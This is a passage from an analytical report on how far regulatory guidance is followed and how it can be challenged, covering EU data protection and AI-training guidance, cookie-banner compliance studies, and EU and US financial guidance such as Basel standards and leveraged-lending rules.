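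The federation won this point but lost the case because the court found the guidelines valid. Some lawyers were also unconvinced by the reasoning, including Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the court. He thought it hardly made sense to refuse review by one route and allow it by another, the Debrecen Sun reported. The indirect route also depends on a national judge making a referral. When the federation later challenged another set of EBA guidelines, the Conseil d'État did not refer the matter, Quelhas recounts in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*.

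National law can make guidance easier to challenge. In June 2020 the Conseil d'État struck out part of the cookie guidelines issued by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL had declared a general ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking, and the judges held that it could not impose such a ban through guidance.

### Meta and WhatsApp

In April 2024 the EDPB issued an opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of making users either agree to be tracked for advertising or pay a fee. It concluded that large platforms offering only those two choices would not obtain valid consent in most cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asked a court to annul the opinion and award damages.

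Meta argued that if its lead regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission, drafted a decision more lenient than the opinion, authorities in other countries could object. The EDPB would then settle the dispute with a decision that binds them all, and could impose the view it had already published. The Irish authority had told Meta that it felt obliged to take the opinion into account.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed Meta's challenge to an opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) on 29 April 2025 (*Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd contre Comité européen de la protection des données*). The court read the opinion as a framework for analysing each platform case by case. Only a later decision could bind anyone, and the EDPB might revise its view when it saw the facts. The Irish authority's belief that it had to follow the opinion did not make the opinion binding. Meta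 could go to court if a regulator acted against it, and a national judge could then ask the Court of Justice whether the opinion was valid.

The damages claim failed because Meta's expected loss of advertising revenue was hypothetical and the opinion could not directly cause it. If Meta chose to add a free option, any loss would result from that choice. So a company that complies with mistaken guidance will struggle to recover the cost from the body that wrote it. Meta appealed in July 2025, complaining of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning", according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025).

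WhatsApp, another Meta company, had a stronger case because the EDPB had already used its binding power. The Irish authority investigated WhatsApp's transparency and circulated a draft decision in December 2020, and six other authorities objected. In July 2021 the EDPB found additional infringements and told the Irish authority to raise the fines, which came to €225 million. The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge to the EDPB's decision because it regarded that decision as an intermediate step. It told the company to challenge the Irish decision in the Irish courts.

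On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). It held that the EDPB's decision was final on the points in dispute and bound the national authorities. The decision also directly concerned WhatsApp, because the Irish authority had no discretion to reach another result. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the law. The judgment also allows Meta's challenge to a €1.2 billion fine, the largest in the GDPR's history, to proceed, as Newman (2026) notes in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*.

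The Meta order concerned an opinion, but its reasoning and that of the French banking case should also apply to EDPB guidelines.

| Act | Can a company seek annulment in the EU courts? | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB guidelines and general opinions | No | A national court may ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid |
| EDPB binding decision in a dispute between authorities | Yes, if it directly concerns the company | A national court may refer it, but probably not for a company that could have sued directly |
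| National authority's final decision | No | Appeal in the national courts |

Before the WhatsApp judgment, the national court decided whether to involve the Court of Justice and what to ask it, as National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) explains. A company that now sues directly chooses its own arguments. However, companies may have to challenge a binding decision quickly or lose the chance to object, because EU case law stops a party that clearly could have sought annulment from raising the same objection later in a national court. The deadline for seeking annulment is about two months.

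The main difficulty in challenging guidance is getting to court. A company that follows an EDPB opinion gives the regulator no reason to issue a decision against it, so there is usually nothing to appeal. To challenge the opinion, the company has to refuse to follow it, go through an investigation and risk a fine. The investigation into WhatsApp began in December 2018, and more than seven years passed before the company even established that it could sue the EDPB.

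### The American rules

In the United States, much of the argument is about procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to invite public comments on regulations, but it exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", which include guidance. If an agency uses guidance to impose a new duty, a court can set the document aside because the agency skipped the required comment process.

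American judges have sometimes assessed guidance by how officials use it rather than by its label. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down EPA guidance on monitoring pollution because officials were treating it as binding when they issued permits. Meta made a similar argument in the EU courts in Luxembourg and lost. American companies often lose too, because they must first show that the guidance is "final agency action", which normally means that legal consequences flow from it. Agencies can easily guard against a challenge by stating on the cover that the document binds nobody, but a drug maker still has reason to follow it because it needs the agency's approval.

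Three Supreme Court rulings set the current limits. *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) arose when the Labor Department reversed its view on whether mortgage loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The court held that an agency may change an interpretive rule, as well as issue one, without inviting comments. This removed a procedural requirement that lower courts had added, but the court also confirmed that interpretive rules lack the force of law.

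*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limited judges' deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Judges may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, represent the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgement. A reading that an agency adopts for a lawsuit, or one that takes companies by surprise, doesn't qualify.

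*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron*, the doctrine under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, though an agency's view can still persuade them. The ruling's direct effect on guidance is limited, because most guidance had not qualified for *Chevron* deference. Both *Kisor* and *Loper Bright* improve a company's odds in court, but they do little for a company that won't sue for fear of antagonizing the agency.

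Presidents have added their own rules on guidance and revoked their predecessors'. In 2019 Donald Trump ordered agencies to publish their guidance in searchable databases and to state that it was not binding. Joe Biden revoked that order in January 2021. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one, and his order counts guidance documents as regulations. The following month the attorney general reinstated a ban on Justice Department guidance that tries to create binding duties. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once.

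### Law without lawmakers?

Critics object that guidance lets regulators make rules that no legislature voted on and few courts will review. In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz accuses the EDPB of "acting like an unaccountable legislator". On this view, national authorities treat the Board's interpretations as mandatory, companies adjust their products, and any indirect review comes "too little, too late". The later WhatsApp judgment addresses this complaint for binding decisions but not for opinions and guidelines.

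The usual reply is that companies want the clarity guidance gives them, as Parrillo's interviewees did. Without guidance, officials would still have to interpret the statute, but they would do so case by case. Other companies would learn the official interpretation only after the first one to guess wrong was fined. Case-by-case enforcement does let a judge review each interpretation, but only after the penalty and on one company's facts.

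This argument supports issuing guidance more strongly than it supports skipping public consultation, because regulators could consult first and still give companies their answer. The US Food and Drug Administration invites comments on drafts of its most important guidance. The EDPB usually consults on guidelines, but it has only eight weeks to issue a general opinion, extendable by six, which leaves little time for consultation. Consultation also has drawbacks, since some American drafts stay unfinished for years and companies follow them in the meantime.

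Guidance is less predictable than regulation, which takes longer to make and undo. After *Perez*, an agency can abandon an interpretation about as easily as it adopted it, and a company that has rebuilt a product around the old interpretation may have little recourse.

The accountability problem is more serious for companies that cannot afford a long court case. Meta could refuse to follow an opinion, wait for a decision and pay lawyers for as long as the case took. A small drug developer with one product and enough cash for a year cannot do this, so the guidance it follows may never come before a judge.

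## Have websites, platforms and AI developers followed data protection guidance?

Disputes over data protection guidance seldom reach a judge, but the public can see whether websites follow some of it. For example, anyone can check whether a cookie banner has a "reject all" button, so researchers have measured cookie banners more thoroughly than anything else in the field.

A cookie is a small text file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies keep a shopping basket working, while others let advertising companies whose code the site has embedded follow people from one site to the next. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for any cookie the site doesn't strictly need, and the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Neither law mentions a reject button, but regulators have said in their guidance that consent isn't free if refusing takes more effort than accepting.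 Counting reject buttons is therefore a fairly direct test of whether websites follow regulators' interpretation of the law.

### The French campaign

The CNIL published new cookie guidelines and a practical recommendation on 1 October 2020, after a public consultation. Refusing cookies had to be as easy as accepting them, and websites had until 31 March 2021 to adapt. The CNIL then checked 125 sites online and issued 94 orders to comply, in three waves between May and December 2021. It closed these cases once the sites had fixed their banners, according to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023).

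The CNIL gave the largest companies no such second chance, because it thought they knew the rules and could afford to follow them. Its eight cookie fines from 2020 to 2022 came to €421 million, but some of them had little to do with the new guidelines. In December 2020, during the grace period, it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for setting cookies without consent, which was already illegal. The fines that concerned the reject button came on 31 December 2021, with €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook.

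France could fine these companies itself because any national authority can enforce the ePrivacy Directive on its own territory. GDPR cases against them usually go to the authority in the country where a company has its European base, which for most of them is Ireland.

The CNIL's laboratory monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France from January 2021 to August 2022. It counted the third-party cookies (those set by a company other than the site's owner) that appeared before the visitor clicked on anything. The share of sites with more than six fell from 24% to 12%, and the share with none rose from 20% to 29%.

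The CNIL credits its action plan as a whole, and these figures can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the fines. The first measurement came three months after the guidelines, so it misses any immediate changes. By the last measurement, the deadline had passed and the CNIL had issued all 94 orders and both reject-button fines. There is no comparison group, and some of the fall might have happened anyway, since browsers had begun to block third-party cookies and advertisers were looking for substitutes. The CNIL also says that it wasn't assessing compliance. Some third-party cookies are necessary for a site to work, and setting two advertising cookies before asking for consent breaks the rules just as setting ten does.

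The 94 orders are better evidence of what guidance achieves alone. After six months of warning, about three-quarters of the sites the CNIL checked still hadn't complied. The CNIL concentrated on popular sites and probably on suspicious ones, so the rate of non-compliance across the French web may have been lower. Binding orders eventually brought the 94 recipients into compliance.

French users did use the new buttons. In June 2022, 39% of people in the CNIL's survey refused cookies. In an interview reported by Newman (2026) in *EU privacy rules spur platforms' behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*, CNIL commissioner Bertrand du Marais said that refusing or managing cookies had roughly doubled since the 2020 guidelines. He placed the turning point "after the recommendation and when the first sanctions were imposed", which again does not separate the effect of the recommendation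 from that of the sanctions. The early fines did not end cookie violations by the biggest companies. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million over cookies, its largest fine yet, and the retailer Shein €150 million.

### Six years of archived banners

Web archives are more useful for separating the effects of guidance from those of fines, because they show what a banner looked like before and after each date. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,364 sites, with up to 500 popular websites from each of 30 countries (the EU's 27 members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The researchers combined snapshots from two archives to replay each site as it stood at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024, and used software to find the banner and classify its buttons.

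Their best-known result comes from a smaller group of 2,479 sites where the software found a banner throughout the period. In September 2018, 73 of these sites (2.94%) let visitors reject as well as accept. Six years later, 760 did (30.66%), about ten times as many, but more than two-thirds still did not.

Most of the growth came in two bursts. The first, in 2022, followed the Google and Facebook fines and a wave of complaints from noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The second ran from December 2023 to September 2024 and has no firm explanation. Dimova and colleagues suggest that new EDPB guidelines on the ePrivacy Directive may have contributed. Google may also have contributed when, in January 2024, it began requiring publishers that show its ads in Europe to use consent software it had certified.

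The French sites are the most informative. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in reject buttons after the CNIL's recommendation or after the grace period ended in March 2021. They misdate the recommendation to January 2020, when it was only a draft, but this doesn't affect the result for the March deadline. Change came quickly after the fines of 31 December 2021. By March 2022, 16% more of the French sites had a reject option, and another 22% added one by September. Some of the later sites may have been copying Google, which announced in April that it would redesign its banner.

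The fines seem to have prompted site owners to change their banners, though without the guidelines they wouldn't have known what to change. However, only 81 French sites had a banner throughout, so a dozen owners choosing differently would move the rate by 15 percentage points.

### Guidance and enforcement across countries

Dimova and colleagues also compared 23 countries, counting cookie cases in a public database of national decisions and noting whether each authority had published guidance. The table shows seven of these countries.

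| Country | Guidance published | Cookie cases | Total fines | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2020 | 15 | None listed | 60.6% |
| Spain | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 74 | €37.0 million | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None listed | None listed | None listed | 42.7% |
| France | 2020 | 43 | €645.3 million | 42.0% |
| Netherlands | 2019 | 14 | €1.2 million | 25.8% |
| Greece | 2020 | 4 | €0.4 million | 20.7% |
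| Lithuania | None listed | None listed | None listed | 14.1% |

Compliance correlated more strongly with the existence of guidance (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On its face, this suggests that guidance improves compliance more than enforcement does.

But the twelve countries with dated guidance also account for 260 of the 287 cases. On average, 38% of their sites had a reject option in September 2024, compared with 24% in the ten countries without guidance, and the data can't be used to separate the effect of guidance from that of the cases. Timing is another problem, because Austria had the third-highest average over the whole six years even though its authority published its guidance only in 2023. Public concern about privacy may explain the busier regulators, the guidance and the better banners.

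Denmark is the best evidence that guidance can work without fines. Its rate is by far the highest, and the database lists no cookie fines there. Dimova and colleagues think local software explains some of the differences between countries, and Cookiebot, one of the most popular types of banner software, is Danish. Slovakia did nearly as well as Spain despite having no recorded guidance or cases, which the researchers attribute to spillover from elsewhere in the EU.

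### Who changed the banners?

Many site owners buy or download their consent banner from a vendor instead of designing it themselves. The share of sites using vendors' banner software rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024. A few vendors could in principle bring thousands of sites into compliance by changing their default settings.

Dimova and colleagues studied 18 vendors of consent-banner software and concluded that site owners made most of the changes to banners. Reject options became more common at about the same pace on sites with and without vendor software, and no major vendor ever moved all its customers to a compliant banner, even after the French fines. Vendors have a reason to hold back, because customers that depend on advertising want as many visitors as possible to click "accept", and some vendors sell tools to raise that number.

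Still, the share of sites with a reject option varies widely by vendor. In 2024, it was 55% for sites using Cookiebot, 13% for those using a free tool called Cookies Consent, and 27% for those with no vendor. Better products may make owners more careful, or may attract owners who already are. Cookiebot's biggest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the French fines, so fear of those fines can't explain it.

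Letters to individual companies seem to work better than general guidance. In May 2021 noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 sites that used OneTrust, another vendor. By August, 42% had fixed the problems. Among OneTrust sites in the archive study, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, though the French fines also came during that period.

The archive study has several weaknesses. Its software found only 53% of the banners that people found by hand on 500 sites, partly because the archives' snapshots come from the United States and some sites show banners only to Europeans. The missed banners would distort the trend only if they changed at a different pace from the others. The software also recognised just 65% of the banners that lacked a reject button, so the true compliance rate may be lower than 30.66%. The country and vendor comparisons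 counted a reject option on a second screen as compliant, although it does not meet the French rule. Vincent Toubiana, a co-author, works for the CNIL. The findings are favourable to the CNIL's fines but not to its guidelines, so any bias towards the authority did not affect every result.

Studies that test more requirements find less compliance. Dimova and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Nouwens and colleagues, who judged only 15% of consent banners on popular sites minimally compliant, and a 2024 study by Bouhoula and colleagues, who found at least one violation on 72.2% of sites. Bouhoula and colleagues examined about 97,000 websites using software that clicked the consent buttons. Of the sites that offered a way to reject cookies, 65% probably kept collecting data after the visitor rejected them, so a site can follow the visible parts of the guidance and still break the law.

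### Meta and "consent or pay"

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between accepting tracking for personalised ads and paying a monthly subscription. Meta relied on a Court of Justice judgment from that July, which allowed platforms to offer a version without tracking "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection authorities asked the EDPB for guidance on such choices, and it responded with *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), which Meta later challenged in court.

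SCL's *EDPB issues opinion* explains that the EDPB rejected, in most cases, a choice only between accepting tracking and paying. The EDPB also advised large platforms that charge for a version without tracking to consider adding a free version without behavioural advertising, which would use less personal data or none. Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) objected that this created a "quasi-mandatory condition" that is not in the GDPR. The advertising trade group was right that the EDPB meant to put pressure on platforms, but Meta did not give in quickly.

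Meta kept its two options for another seven months, then added a free choice with "less personalised ads" in November 2024. *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, criticises that version because users reached the new option only later in the process and its description was unclear and not neutral.

By then Meta also faced a binding rule. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse to have their data combined across services. The European Commission, which enforces the act, had told Meta in July 2024 that its model appeared to break it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for the original two-way choice, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports, but did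 not decide whether the November version complied. When Meta proposed only limited further changes, the Commission warned it in June of possible daily fines, according to RTÉ. In December Meta committed to letting users choose between seeing fully personalised ads and sharing less data, starting in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) calls this the first such choice on Meta's networks.

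The DMA therefore deserves most of the credit. Meta acted after the Commission's formal steps, and in the meantime it fought the EDPB's opinion in court. The opinion may have helped indirectly, since the DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent and the EDPB had already explained why two options weren't enough. But the opinion alone probably wouldn't have achieved the same result, at least against a company that stood to lose part of its European advertising revenue by complying.

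Smaller companies have had less reason to change because the opinion concerns large online platforms. Du Marais observes that news publishers now rely heavily on "pay or consent".

### Training AI on personal data

Nothing in the GDPR deals specifically with training a language model on text that people have posted online. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train on European users' posts after the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to. In August the Irish authority went to the High Court over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Mondaq's *Firm but fair* notes that this was the first time the authority had used this power. X agreed to suspend the processing, and the authority then asked the EDPB for a common European position.

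The result, Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, allows a developer to treat a trained model as anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it, on purpose or through ordinary use, is insignificant. The EDPB also accepted that developers may train on personal data without consent on the basis of "legitimate interest", provided they have a lawful purpose and show that they need the data for it and that people's rights don't outweigh it. Safeguards such as filtering the data or letting people object beforehand count in the developer's favour. If the training was unlawful, using the model afterwards may be unlawful too, unless the model is anonymous. A company that deploys someone else's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer built it.

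This is vaguer than the rule on reject buttons. Authorities have to assess it case by case, and researchers can't crawl thousands of training sets the way Dimova and colleagues crawled websites. Almost all the evidence on what AI developers did next comes from regulators describing their own work.

Meta went back to the Irish authority with a revised plan that offered clearer notices, more warning and an easier form for objecting. It began training on adults' public posts in May 2025. Meta followed the guidance in a loose sense, but doing so also let it train on the data as it had wanted.

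Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervised about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Companies consult it before launch under a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" (Data Protection Commission, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026). In the DPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), officials wrote that the EDPB's opinion let them give consistent advice, and counted 97 recommendations to companies including Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok. An award entry is unlikely to mention recommendations that companies ignored. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 72% of the DPC's supervision decisions involved transparency problems, so even companies that sought advice often had not met one of the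 GDPR's basic requirements when they approached it.

The most convincing Irish example is also the newest. On 4 December 2026 the authority announced in the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages and emails that their AI agents could reach. After talks with the authority, they committed not to. The regulator knows the companies' original plans, so it can compare their conduct with them. Studies of voluntary environmental programmes usually had no such baseline. However, the authority didn't name the companies, and a company might propose an ambitious plan so that it has something to give up. The authority also told them that such training would break the GDPR and that it would act if necessary, which is closer to an enforcement warning than to general guidance.

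### The British commitments

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar approach. In 2025 it began supervising developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. In an early account, *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO says its talks led to changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta.

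On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the 11 AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, Grok's maker xAI, because it was formally investigating the company (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

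Nearly all the chosen companies therefore took part, which is rare for a voluntary arrangement. How well they have adhered is still unknown, because the total for changes "made, or committed to make" combines finished work with promises. The promised changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. The arrangement's effect is even harder to judge, because most of these companies were dealing with the Irish authority over the same issues and may have made some of the changes for both regulators.

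A developer that keeps every commitment may still not comply with the law. The ICO acknowledged that current training practices make compliance difficult, and it has raised the problem with the government. Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is the hardest to handle lawfully. The GDPR bans its use unless an exception applies, and none fits model training well, as Jameson explains in *Mind the gap*. Yet a developer that copies much of the web will inevitably collect some. In draft guidelines from 2026, the EDPB suggests that this incidental collection may fall outside the ban if the developer didn't intend it, couldn't easily have foreseen it, takes steps to avoid spreading the data and is doing something similar to running a search engine.

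If the EDPB adopts that reading, some developers will become compliant without changing anything. Adherence can rise because companies change their practices or because guidance changes to match them, and measuring adherence alone would count both as success.

The British arrangement may soon become more binding. The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026).

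### Codes that hardly anyone wrote

The GDPR also encourages industries to write their own guidance. A trade association can draft a code of conduct for a data protection authority to approve. If the code covers several countries, the EDPB gives an opinion first. An accredited body must monitor the companies that join and can suspend or exclude those that break the code.

Few industries have an approved EU-wide code of conduct under the GDPR. The first two, both for cloud computing providers, were approved in May and June 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect. One for companies that run clinical trials followed in 2024. Some countries have also approved national codes.

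A company that joins an approved code gets limited legal protection. Authorities must take membership into account when they set a fine, and the company can cite it as evidence of compliance, but it can still be fined. It also has to pay for monitoring, and it gives an outside body a reason to look for faults. Cloud providers have an incentive to join that websites and social networks lack. Under the GDPR, a business may hand personal data only to suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting it, and membership helps a cloud provider show its customers that it does. Providers sign up particular services rather than everything they sell, so a well-known company's membership may cover only part of its business.

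## Do banks and their supervisors follow financial guidance?

Banks cannot opt out of supervision the way a cloud provider can decline to join a code of conduct. At the largest American banks, examiners work on the premises all year. They read loan files and internal reports that outsiders never see, and they grade the bank's management. A poor grade can delay an acquisition or bring closer, more expensive supervision, even without a fine or court case. This makes p in the earlier inequality high for anything examiners choose to look at.

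Soft law should therefore work better in finance than almost anywhere else. Financial guidance also has much hard law behind it. American regulators can order a bank to stop any "unsafe or unsound" practice. Congress never defined the phrase, so banks look to guidance to learn what it covers.

Compliance with financial guidance is harder to study than reject buttons on websites, which anyone can count, because bank examiners' letters and grades are confidential. Most of the evidence comes from supervisors' self-assessments, reviews by their peers, and records of who lent to whom.

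### Comply or explain among supervisors

The EU set up three financial authorities in 2011: the EBA for banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for markets, and a third for insurance and pensions. Article 16 of their founding regulations lets them issue guidelines like those the French banks challenged. National supervisors and financial firms must try to follow these guidelines.

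Normally, only supervisors have to declare whether they comply, and they must do so within two months of the EBA publishing a guideline in every official EU language. A supervisor that does not comply and does not intend to must give reasons. Banks report only where a particular guideline requires it. The EBA then publishes a table of the answers. A supervisor that misses the deadline counts as non-compliant under the standard wording that Better Regulation reproduces from guidelines issued jointly by the three authorities.

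Here, unlike under the UK Corporate Governance Code, one public body explains itself to another, and the banks are not directly involved. A "yes" means a supervisor has adopted the guideline, or reports that it has. It doesn't show what any bank does, so it is closer to a measure of participation than of adherence.

Declared compliance is high, with most entries in the EBA's tables marked "yes" or "intends to comply". Among the exceptions, Croatia answered no to joint guidelines on vetting bank directors, according to the EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* for them. Gibraltar sent nothing within two months on a set of disclosure guidelines, and the EBA recorded "no response". The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, publishes its own list in *Compliance with guidelines and recommendations*. The list gives all notification dates in a single column,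 so readers can't tell which guidelines the ECB already followed and which it only intended to follow.

Counting "intends to comply" as a "yes" makes the compliance rate too high. Belgium's central bank, for example, said it intended to comply with guidelines on banks' funding plans by the end of 2020, once it had finished a circular. The version of the EBA's table updated in February 2025 still lists Belgium as "intends to comply". Under the EBA's general rule, a country that still only intends to comply after the guidelines' start date counts as non-compliant, unless it has begun the necessary legal changes or has no institutions of the kind concerned. Belgium may have finished the circular years ago and never updated its entry, but then the table would be unreliable because it is out of date.

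### What peer reviews found

The three authorities also send teams to check how supervisors apply the guidelines. These peer reviews cover a few subjects a year in a sample of countries, and their results are more mixed than those in the tables.

In January 2023 the EBA reported on how supervisors license payment companies, which it had issued guidelines on in 2017. Supervisors were asking applicants for more consistent information than before, as the guidelines intended, but they differed widely in how closely they examined it. Getting a licence took less than half a year in some countries and more than a year and a half in others, and the EBA worried that companies would apply wherever the scrutiny was lightest. Supervisors could all truthfully say they followed the guidelines and still differ this much, because the guidelines specified which documents to request much more precisely than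 how to judge them.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. ESMA then examined how BaFin, the German financial supervisor, and a private body that shared the work of checking company accounts had applied ESMA's guidelines on financial reporting. It found weaknesses in BaFin's independence from the finance ministry, in how both bodies chose companies to examine, and in the examination of Wirecard itself. ESMA picked this case because something had gone badly wrong, so the findings don't show how the average supervisor performs. By contrast, the EBA's 2022 review of how supervisors assess banks' computer systems concluded that most had largely applied the guidelines.

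The tables record whether supervisors say they have adopted a text, while the reviews examine whether they apply it. A supervisor can adopt a text quickly, but applying it takes staff, time and a willingness to displease the firms it supervises. The declarations are good evidence that "comply or explain" gets a common text into national rulebooks, but only weak evidence that supervision has become the same across Europe.

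### The Basel standards

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. The committee has no legal authority, so its standards are soft law. It intends governments and regulators to write them into domestic law, and they bind a bank only once that happens.

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has sent teams of officials to compare each member's rules with the standards and grade them on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. Eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules met the standard in full. The part on derivatives got the lowest grade, mainly because the EU had excused banks from holding capital against one kind of loss on trades with companies, governments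 and pension funds. The EU kept the exemption after the assessment.

Other members, including Switzerland and China, changed their rules while the assessors were still at work. Most voluntary schemes achieve less through outside review. The EU could accept a poor grade because no court enforces it and because the EU's size makes it hard for other countries to shut out its banks.

The grades cover the text of the rules, and banks applying the same rules can still reach different answers. In 2013 the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical borrowers. Their estimates differed enough that a bank reporting a 10% capital ratio might have reported anything from 8% to 12% using another bank's estimates. Some of that spread comes from genuine differences of opinion about risk, but banks' results can clearly differ a lot even under rules that earned a good grade.

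Members also consider what other members have done. The EU twice postponed its new rules on trading risk, most recently to 2027, because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks would have faced higher costs than their American competitors.

### The American guidance on leveraged lending

Leveraged loans, which go to companies already deep in debt, provide the best test of whether banks follow guidance. Private equity firms use these loans to buy companies. A bank typically arranges the loan for a fee and sells most of the debt to investors, so it has less reason to care whether the borrower can repay.

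In March 2013 the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced their 2001 guidance on leveraged lending. They wanted banks to lend only where the borrower could pay its debts down to a sustainable level, whether the bank kept the loan or sold it. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* states that debt above six times a company's EBITDA (its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) "raises concerns for most industries", and market participants remembered that number. A company with EBITDA of $100 million and debts of $650 million would exceed it.

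The guidance had loose legal backing. The regulators warned that poor risk management at a bank with a large leveraged lending business could contribute to a finding of unsafe and unsound practices. Otherwise, they gave banks a lot of discretion. Each bank was to write its own definition of a leveraged loan, and the regulators offered common indicators, such as total debt above four times EBITDA.

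Banks changed little at first. A bank that turned down a heavily indebted borrower would lose the fee to a rival, and nobody yet knew how examiners would treat a loan at 6.5 times EBITDA. The Federal Reserve later said that the share of new large corporate loans going to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA had peaked twice, in 2007 and 2014.

On 7 November 2014 the regulators answered 26 questions in the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. They denied that the threshold of six times EBITDA was a "bright line" and promised to consider everything else about the loan. They did clarify the consequences. Examiners grade individual loans, and any grade below "pass" marks a loan as weak. The regulators now said that they had criticised banks for making loans that deserved such a grade from the start, and that banks' policies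 should deter such loans. Examiners would read a bank's policies and also test individual loans, mostly during their yearly review of large loans shared among several lenders.

The answers also closed several loopholes. The guidance applied to loans that a bank meant to sell entirely, loans made through non-bank subsidiaries, and deals where the bank promised only its best efforts to find lenders. Banks could not define a loan as unleveraged just because it was not for a takeover. Examiners would object to loan agreements that inflated EBITDA without good reason, since a higher EBITDA makes the same debt look smaller.

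In *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017), Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the guidance mainly affected the largest and most closely supervised banks, and only after the clarification. Leveraged lending moved to non-banks, such as investment firms that take no deposits and have no bank supervisor. In *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, Calem, Correa and Lee (2017) also found that regulated banks' share of risky term loans (loans for a fixed period to companies with low credit ratings) fell notably after the clarification.

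This design is stronger than that of the studies of voluntary environmental programmes. The banks did not volunteer, so the usual selection bias does not arise. The guidance and the clarification came 20 months apart, which gives researchers two dates to test. The effect was largest where supervision was closest, as expected if examiners caused it.

Comparing banks with non-banks overstates the clarification's effect, however, because non-banks pick up loans that banks refuse. Suppose banks make 100 risky loans a year and non-banks make 50, and after the clarification banks make 80 and non-banks 70. Subtracting the non-banks' change from the banks' change gives a drop of 40 loans, but banks cut only 20, and the total number of loans did not change. Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks reduces the problem but does not remove it, since smaller banks can pick up loans too.

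Even so, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. The OCC and FDIC, which later withdrew the guidance, blamed it in a joint statement for "a significant drop" in regulated banks' share of the market (OCC, 2025). Agencies have a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a document they want to withdraw, but Kim, Plosser and Santos had no such motive and reached much the same conclusion eight years earlier.

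### A rule that never went to Congress

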